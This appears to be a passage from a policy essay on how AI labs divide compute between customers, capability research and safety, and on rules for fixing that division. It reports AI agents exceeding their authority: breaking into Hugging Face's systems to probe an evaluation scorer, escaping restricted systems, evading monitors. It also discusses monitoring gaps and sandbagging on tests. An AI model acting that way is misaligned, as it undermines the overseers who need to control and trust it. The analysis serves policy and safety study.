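| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion (51 per cent) | At least $5.93 billion (66 per cent) | Press estimate |

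The percentages are calculated from these amounts, not reported by Anthropic. The first row for customers is an upper limit because it includes the whole *cost of revenue*, which is what a company spends on supplying the things it sells. When service to people who use Claude without paying is included, the upper limit for all service is about 34 per cent, down from 49 per cent a year earlier.

Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled, even as its share of the company's total compute spending fell. Of the extra $6.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute, about a fifth went to serving paying customers and at least seven-tenths to research and internal use.

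Dollars also understate the growth in service, because each dollar now buys more. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than the model before it. Such savings come from research, so some of the research share quickly becomes service. Conversely, some of what is recorded as service is research, such as when a customer of Anthropic uses Claude to build a rival AI model.

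Customers paid for most of this research. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and its operating loss was $693 million, so customers covered about 96 per cent of its running costs. Compute and infrastructure took 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This fits the economists' view that revenue from serving customers pays for improvement.

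The accounts also give a rough check on the return to research. Estimated spending on research and internal compute grew nearly fivefold in a year. If Anthropic's research effort grew equally fast while efficiency still only tripled, the return to research would be about 0.7 instead of 1, and each point on the index would have to make research 22 per cent more productive. This calculation relies on one company's spending on one input, so it shouldn't carry much weight. But it suggests that a company can spend far more on research and still be moving away from the threshold.

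No other leading developer has published accounts in this form, and estimates for the others mostly cover how they divide their research compute. Studies cited by Cunningham and colleagues find that Chinese developers, like OpenAI, use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much companies spend on running AI researchers. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its coding models grew a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Without the starting point, nobody outside the company can tell whether those models now use a hundredth of its research compute or most of it.

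Epoch AI estimates that these companies don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so they don't represent the world's machines either. If they used half of it and all divided their share as Anthropic does, only about a third of all AI compute would go to their research and internal use.

### Reading returns from a company's spending

A company that uses chips for research presumably expects them to be worth at least as much there as they would be serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that if a company spends its money efficiently, its spending on each research input reflects how much it believes that input contributes. Those beliefs may be wrong.

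Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue for its research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in about $6.80. Anthropic says that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could probably have sold more. Moving a tenth of its research and internal compute to customers would have brought in about $4 billion if the extra service had sold at the same price. It might have sold for less, since the most eager customers probably buy first. But even half the price would have brought in $2 billion in six months, so Anthropic's managers must have expected something valuable in return for giving it up.

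They may not have expected higher capability to be worth that much in itself. A company also loses customers if its rivals' models pull ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop" of self-improvement and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On that reading, competition accounts for some of the research.

Part of the pattern arises because Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it used in early 2026 reflect what it expected in 2024 and 2025. Demand then grew much faster than the supply of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Much of that increase could be due to unexpectedly high demand rather than the models becoming five times as valuable to run.

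When a company buys computing power in advance, it fixes the total amount more than how that amount is divided. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool for all kinds of work, so in principle it can move chips from research to serving customers at short notice. It can also rent extra compute for a short time at a higher price. It does not disclose how it chooses between training, research and serving customers.

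The incentives could be very different in a few years. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's agreements for future compute at roughly $800 billion in total, and estimates that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. It can leave most of the agreements only in special circumstances, such as a supplier's failure to deliver, but it can end the one with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

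Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a podcast early in 2026 that if he misjudged growth by a single year, or if demand grew fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). A cautious company will therefore order less compute than it might be able to sell. If demand turns out to be high, it has to ration chips between customers and research, as Anthropic has been doing.

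If demand is lower than expected, the company must still pay for its chips, and it can use the idle ones for research at almost no extra cost. Its research share would then rise even if its managers expected very little from the research. The same two-thirds share can therefore reflect great confidence in improvement when chips are scarce, or weak sales when they are plentiful. To tell which, an outsider needs to know what the company could have earned from those chips at the time.

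People still make this choice at Anthropic, though only a few do. After the sale of shares, its co-founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while a trust of outsiders with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' profits against the interests of others it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements don't set a minimum for service or a limit on improvement.

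The research share also includes work that doesn't make models stronger. Experiments on reducing bad behaviour, like those of Chen and colleagues, presumably count as research in the accounts, as do tests that lead a company to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If it used the chips this freed to study those concerns, its research share would have stayed the same while its models improved more slowly.

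## Whether people would keep the decision

At Anthropic, people can still move chips from research to customers. But deciding how the chips are divided is only one of the three tests of human control. The other two are whether people can see the division and whether they can reverse it.

Suppose a company's directors want to cut research from two-thirds of their compute to half. They can see the division if they have reliable figures on what the chips are doing, from some source besides the machines using them. They can set it if the chips are actually reassigned when they give the order. They can reverse it if they could restore the old shares a year later. By then they may have signed long contracts, dismissed the engineers who knew how to work without machines, or fallen so far behind a rival that changing back would ruin the company. Directors might be able to see and set the shares for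 years while gradually losing the ability to reverse them.

It also matters which people would keep the decision. Anthropic's prospectus gave the public a rough view of how the company allocates its compute, but nobody outside the company gained any power to change that allocation.

People could lose control by delegating until they only approve what machines propose. They could also keep their formal authority while rivalry makes every choice except one too damaging. Or machines could divert effort to improving themselves without permission.

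### Delegation

A manager might ask a machine how to divide next month's chips, check its reasoning carefully and agree. After a year of good advice she checks less, and by then the company has grown too complicated for her to check much anyway. She still signs every plan, so her formal authority hasn't changed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how something like this could happen to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well now partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, which is a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when nobody demands it. If AI could do the work, that reason would disappear. Deliberate steering would weaken too, because strikes have no force when nobody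 needs the workers, and people without wages have little to spend.

Their nearest real example is the *rentier state*, whose government is funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. It needs less from them, so it can ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Governments that needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers had more reason to extend schooling and political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be more like the rentier state.

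People could lose the decision even if machines obeyed them. Politicians might still nominally make the laws but rely on AI to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what existing law means. People might also grow richer as they lost influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Someone with a secure 1 per cent of an economy that kept doubling would soon be rich but would have little say over the other 99 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food.

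Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed and responded, perhaps by having the government tax AI companies and share out the money, the problem would move to the state. Citizens would go from funding the government to depending on it, just as it stopped needing their work. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. Owning property may not protect people either. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

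The comparison with oil states has exceptions, though. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. People who secure their rights while others still need their work might therefore keep those rights once their work is no longer needed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one. It points out that such accounts commonly assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt because improvement needs money and political peace. If people lost their wages quickly, AI companies might lose so many customers that improvement slowed before people had lost much power. Other automated firms could replace those customers, as in Korinek's model, but only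 if they had already grown large enough. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe plausibly explains the direction of change but not its speed.

They suggested tracking the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI. Anthropic has since published a related figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers who does its research but not who decides what to research. The paper uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

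Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By then, more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

The measurement relied heavily on Claude. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

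Two Claude models may well share the same blind spots, so a mistake in the investigation could survive the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Outside checks can expose weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed how people used its models, and METR thought that the survey's small sample and framing left little evidence about the overall risk. METR added that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, before it automated all of it.

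Even a perfectly accurate index would not show who chooses the work. At level 4, a person still gives the instruction but then does little except supervise. The 26 per cent is therefore a rough measure of how often people now supervise research as it is carried out instead of directing it, and it rose from almost nothing in six months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of it. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a plan for the year might fill one page while the code that carries it out fills thousands.

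OpenAI's researchers were still doing more than approving. Over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But the agents' running time was growing quickly. Before June 2026, it totaled less than the researchers' working hours, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If checking a day of an agent's work takes a tenth of a day, checking all of it would already have taken nearly a third of the researchers' time. At ten agent days for each human day, it would take all their time, and beyond that people would have to check less or have machines do it.

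Anthropic is already running into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint on the company's work. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still direct the research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 people, or even 100,000. At the lower figure, each person would have less than five minutes to review what a colleague would once have done in a day. At the higher figure, they would have half a minute. That might be enough time to choose goals, but it is hardly enough to find out whether the machines are pursuing them.

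### Rivalry

Checking takes time, so a company that checks carefully may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to push firms towards giving machines more authority. The directors would keep their legal power over the division, but handing over more authority would be the only way to stay competitive.

On thezvi's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that models that build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic can consistently issue this warning and still go ahead if its managers believe that their rivals will go ahead anyway.

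Anthropic had already changed its own rules in this direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it writes for itself, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. At most one company can have such a lead at a time. If every developer adopted the same condition, no more than one would have to pause at a time, and none would have to in a close race.

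Anthropic's reason, as The Next Web reports it, is that a pause by one company would simply change who leads. How much force this has depends on the length of the pause. Suppose two companies start level and both triple their efficiency every year, the pace that Cunningham and colleagues start from. If one stops completely and the other continues, the gap grows as follows:

| Length of the pause | How far ahead the rival is afterwards |
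|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.03 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.04 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3 times |

The table probably overstates the loss, because a company can keep learning from small experiments during a pause and may copy some of its rival's discoveries. Even if the table is right, few customers would notice a difference of 3 or 4 per cent. Rivalry is therefore a poor reason to refuse a two-week pause, though a much better reason to refuse a six-month one.

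Shareholders can also press a company to keep going, but Anthropic's seven founders have a voting majority that protects them against that. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that a single share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes, and that any four of them can decide how to cast it. After the sale of shares, each founder's own shares would carry another 1.6 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together they would have about 61 per cent. The founders also hold some of the posts that matter most for the division, including chief executive (Dario Amodei) and chief compute officer (Tom Brown).

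The trust that chooses most of the directors limits the founders' power, although thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a warning in the filing that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. The founders could use it to defend an expensive pause against investors who wanted growth. It would not protect them from rivals, or from suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for compute. The same votes would also let the founders speed up over the objections of outside shareholders who preferred caution.

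### Diversion

Machines could also divert effort to purposes that nobody chose. AI agents repeatedly exceeded their authority in 2026. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents after a broad review of its models' activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They had certainly diverted effort, but apparently not to make themselves more capable.

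This doesn't show that such agents would never divert effort to self-improvement. In a short evaluation, an agent has little time for an improvement to be worth the effort, so we would expect little self-improvement there even if almost any goal favours it. An agent with a long-term goal and control of a training run would be a better test.

It might also be much harder to catch. The agents in a company's research department already work on improving its models, so a little unauthorised improvement would look like ordinary work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint. If one in a thousand spent its time on an unassigned change to the next model, those 30 agents, working day and night, would put in as many hours as 90 people on eight-hour days, and the company's total use of compute would stay the same.

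Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person, and machines choose which ones. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it makes their view of the division depend on what the machines select.

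OpenAI has tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of restricted systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found ways to reach the internet, move between systems and communicate with agents they were not supposed to be able to reach. OpenAI found no route to the internet that the agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But in a separate review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored.

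Monitoring machines also uses machine effort. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute that it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Without that effort, nobody could be confident of how the rest was being used, but it doesn't itself make models stronger, serve customers or control people. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run a fifth more agents on the same chips, so competition could weaken the protection against diversion too.

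### The pauses of 2026

People sometimes stopped their machines in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. That pause lasted two weeks for the latest models it meant to release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays.

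In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. Reuters reported that month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

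These decisions are good evidence that the companies' managers had not lost control. They noticed problems and gave orders that delayed valuable work, and the work stopped. Anthropic did this even though its revised policy no longer contained the old pledge to pause.

But people can stop one project without changing the division. On 7 August, OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra, then its most advanced model, because of early evidence of dangerous cybersecurity abilities. Over the next week, the compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the compute for its other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculated that the increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra's share of the compute dropped from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

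OpenAI's researchers had found other research to do with the chips. The company expects this to happen whenever it introduces new controls, because compute will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". It might still be safer to improve a weaker model, and some of the work that continued was on safety, but customers did not get the chips.

Cancelling a release can even shift resources away from serving customers. The company has already spent the effort on improving the model, and now customers can't use it. If the chips set aside for running the model go to research instead, a larger share of the company's computing goes to improvement, even though the company looks cautious to outsiders.

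The pauses were also short enough that companies lost fairly little ground. According to the table, a complete stop of 11 days would put a company about 3 per cent behind, and these pauses were only partial. Managers who accept such a loss might still refuse to let a rival get 70 per cent ahead. The pauses are therefore much better evidence about whether people can act on a sudden danger than about whether they can resist competition for a year.

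OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It later told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness they had found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. So the episode gives little reason to think that a government or anyone else outside the company could have made the pause last longer.

The more work companies delegate to agents, the more they will probably lose by reversing course. In August, agents supplied about three-quarters of the combined working hours of OpenAI's researchers and agents. If there were 30 agent days for every human day, switching off all the agents would remove 97 per cent of the combined hours and bring research almost to a halt. People could still give the order, but fewer of them would remember how to do the work without the machines.

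## Rules that reserve machine effort for people

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The companies that paused work that year decided for themselves when to resume, but a law could take that decision away from them.

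The following week, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out four ways to write such a law. The group drafted them in about a week and called them tentative. The main aim is to reduce the risk that people permanently lose control of AI, not to get more service from machines. But companies would need another use for the chips that the law takes away from capability research, and serving customers at least earns money.

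### Four ways to set the division by law

The simplest proposal is a pause on training. Companies would have to use all their compute for running models for outside customers, and leave idle any chips those customers didn't need. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this with very little preparation. Companies might still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. The group therefore sees the pause as a stopgap until training can resume under other rules.

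One such rule would set minimum shares of a company's compute, for example at least 70 per cent for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for openly published safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. Anthropic spent at most about a third of its compute budget on serving customers in early 2026, so it would have had to at least double that share. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the minimums.

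Instead of setting minimum shares, the law could allow companies to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then get each new model before the company's own researchers did. The delay would also make the successor problem less urgent, because a new model could not immediately sabotage research or pass its own goals to the next one. The faster AI improved, the more this rule would slow it, so people who doubt rapid self-improvement will happen have less reason to object.

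The last proposal is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 per cent a month. Three companies each running this risk for 18 months would together have about a 42 per cent chance of causing one. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Even so, the group thinks companies might find the ceiling extremely hard to meet.

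A risk ceiling doesn't directly set the division of effort, so a company could spend heavily on capability research if it used safer methods, even ones that needed ten times as much compute. The group considers this the best rule if assessors can do their job well, but the rule depends on their judgement, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares apply equally to every company and make cheating easier to prove.

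The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a rule that would move resources from automated research to wider use or to safety once AI passes a threshold. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be right once companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would already help today.

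### Checking the shares

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a series of models of these proposals. (He is not the Joshua Gans who modelled the paperclip maker.) Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists what a regulator would have to observe under each rule:

| Rule | Example | What auditors must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 100 per cent to customers | Whether any chips train or improve models |
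| Minimum shares | 70 per cent to customers, 25 per cent to safety | What each chip is doing, and whether the safety results are public |
| Limit on research models | Models at least nine months old | Which model does the research |
| Risk ceiling | 1 per cent a month | The risk itself |

To enforce minimum shares, the AI Futures Project would give auditors about as much access to a company's systems as its employees have, so that they could check that work recorded as external inference serves outsiders. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough. Auditors could also monitor the network connections inside data centres, although that might expose customers' private data.

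Companies don't yet keep the accounts that such an audit would need. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic plans its compute as a total rather than by individual workload. Its estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety relies on rough labels for a single week.

Much research is hard to label because it improves both safety and capability. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project would avoid arguments over each experiment by requiring companies to publish all the code and results from their safety share. A company that used this share to build stronger models would pay for all the research and give the benefit to its competitors.

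But a company would then have good reason to keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, and researchers might learn little from the results about its strongest models. The group would let auditors approve exceptions to the publication rules, such as for code that reveals how a model is built. It would also start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, so that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capability. It would raise the minimum once the publication rules worked.

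Companies could also get around the shares in other ways. A company could have an outside firm generate training examples with its model, then buy them back. Because the firm is a customer, generating the examples would count as external inference even though they improve the company's next model. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. If a company made its models perform badly on tests to avoid stricter minimums, auditors could briefly train the models on research tasks to check for hidden ability.

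These bans don't stop customers from using the machines for their own AI research. If a tenth of external inference went to that, it would take 7 per cent of the company's compute, more than the company itself could use for capability research. Other customers might use the machines to control people. A police force that rents a model to watch a city counts as a customer, just as a hospital does. The 70 per cent minimum therefore reserves compute for outsiders without ensuring that the machines serve people.

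### Extra time at the wrong stage

The AI Futures Project objects that fixed shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. It expects the limit on research models to slow progress at a later stage than fixed shares would, but still prefers a well-run risk ceiling.

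Gan's model helps to explain why this happens. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can do all software engineering, to 1, when it surpasses the best human experts at almost every mental task. The company's total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. If a share *x* of it goes to capability research, progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

The term φ(*F*) represents how productive research is with a model of capability *F*, and Gan assumes it rises tenfold over the whole period. The exponent ε determines how strongly progress responds to compute. He sets it at one half, so halving the research share at a given moment reduces the speed of progress only to 71 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

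In his reference case, 50 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research, and the company gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. His equation can also show what happens if the law cuts the research share to 5 per cent from the start:

| Research share | First half of the capability scale | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
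| 5 per cent | 29.2 months | 4.0 months | 33.1 months |

About 14 of the 15 extra months come in the first half, but Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half. The slower company reaches the halfway point with about five times as much compute as the faster one had there, so a tenth of the usual research share gives it about half the usual research compute. To stop research compute from growing, the law would have to halve the permitted share every six months.

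The same example shows what customers might lose. Gan measures the value of service by the square root of compute multiplied by model quality, which rises tenfold over the period. On the first day, customers would get about 25 per cent more value from a 70 per cent share of compute than from a 45 per cent share. By month 18, customers with the 70 per cent share would get about a third of what the faster company could offer if it had finished its research and given nearly all its chips to customers. This comparison assumes that the faster company avoids a catastrophe.

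### Whether customers or research should pay for safety

If the law requires more safety research, the compute for it has to come from customers, capability research or both. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay better models. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their present share but wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research ends.

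In Gan's model, a regulator may reduce the service customers receive during the 18 months by 11.5 per cent and tries to gain as much safety as possible in return. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers and the shares stay constant throughout the period, safety research gets about 15 per cent of compute instead of 5, and customers get 35 per cent instead of 45. Gan then asks whether the next chip for safety should come from customers or from other research.

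Whether customers should give up chips for extra safety work depends on how much of the freed compute they could use once the frontier is finished. If their share would rise to 95 per cent, delay would deprive them of a lot of service, and taking the chips from them yields about a third more safety per unit of lost service. If they could use only 45 per cent, for example because chips built for training are poorly suited to serving them, taking the chips from elsewhere has about as large an advantage. The break-even share is 63.5 per cent, so customers should give up chips only if their share would be higher.

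Modest changes in the assumptions shift this threshold. If the value of service rises with the fourth root of the amount instead of the square root, customers' last few chips matter much more to them, and capability research should always contribute. If it rises with the three-quarter power, customers should always contribute instead. Capability research should also contribute if it already takes more than 64 per cent of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay.

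Gan applies this last result to Anthropic. Since at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, he concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. That seems too firm, because excluding safety research and the estimated cost of free users could lower the share to about 62 per cent, just below the point where his conclusion would change. Gan acknowledges this possibility.

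In his main example, the timing of safety research matters more than whose compute it uses. If the shares of compute stay constant, safety research that uses customers' compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. The probability drops to 51 per cent if safety gets more than a third of compute at first and its share then falls back to 5 per cent by the middle of the capability scale. Starting early helps because early discoveries protect every later model, and customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are still poor.

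The 75 and 51 per cent figures are not forecasts. To get 75 per cent, the AI Futures Project assumed a full-speed period of 18 months "for the sake of example". The group also supposed that strict risk rules could bring the figure down to about 40 per cent. Gan treated those rules as a one-year pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match. When he started from 25 per cent instead, the same plan reduced the probability to 14 per cent. The model's results therefore follow from these judgements and are not independent evidence of how dangerous AI is.

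### What a regulator can promise

A law that fixes shares determines when each level of capability arrives but leaves the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how well safety research works. A risk ceiling limits the risk instead, which makes the timing uncertain. If safety research goes badly, the company has to slow down until it is safe enough to continue.

Gan asks when regulators could promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. He sets a ceiling of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and a delay of at most a year. In his scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months to do it, its original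 18 plus the permitted year.

If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the job would take 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any rule. Gan puts the minimum productivity needed to keep both at 57 per cent of the assumed level. He also describes a plan that works at 69 per cent or more. Under this plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original path to stronger models a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so an eighth of it is enough for the capability research that used to take half, and the rest goes to safety.

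Under this plan, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 per cent of their service over five years, because service grows so quickly afterwards. As in the ten-year plan, the total does not show what happens to people who need help early. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the service customers lose to the promise. If regulators could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the company could start serving customers after seven and a half months and give them 39 per cent of its compute from then on.

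Gan finds that if safety research doesn't work at all, minimum shares strict enough to delay the finish by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. The company would take the same risky steps but keep dangerous models in use for longer.

### Rival countries

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of China's, but that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came too close, despite the usual objection that any American limit would give China the lead. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might just give China better models to steal.

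Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this objection into his model. A rival starts six months behind and keeps racing whatever the leader does. It advances through its own research and by closing about a tenth of the gap each month through copying. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country:

| Rule in the leading country | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
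| None | 80 per cent |
| 5 per cent to capability research, 25 per cent to safety, 70 per cent to customers | 41 per cent |
| Limit on research models | 87 per cent |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 per cent |

When Gan leaves out the rival, the last two rules make the leader's own development somewhat safer. With a rival, they make the outcome less safe because they slow the leader late in the process. This gives the rival time to catch up, with very capable models that have less safety research behind them. Fixed shares slow the leader early, which the AI Futures Project considers a fault but which is an advantage when there is a rival. A regulator therefore needs to know whether rivals will also slow down before choosing between fixed shares and a risk ceiling.

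Fixed shares can also be too strict, because the rival can overtake the leader if capability research gets less than about 0.85 per cent of compute. The results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending everyone against it. If that danger continues, the probability is 99 per cent without a rule and 86 per cent with the fixed shares in the table.

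An agreement to stop together would avoid much of this, but it gets harder to maintain over time. Both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it began. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, and less than six if it began two years later. With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. By month 19, monitoring would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Gan invented the costs and benefits for the two countries, so these dates are illustrations, too.

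### What governments and companies have adopted

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no such minimum shares. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee check the controls. Gan notes that the accord reserves no compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether that compute should come from customers or capability research. In November 2026 he still described minimum shares as proposals.

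The nearest precedent he cites is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent machines. The pledge did not reserve any compute for customers.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a trial in which companies reserve 5 to 20 per cent of their compute for published safety research. Auditors could instead practise measuring the shares before any law requires companies to change them.
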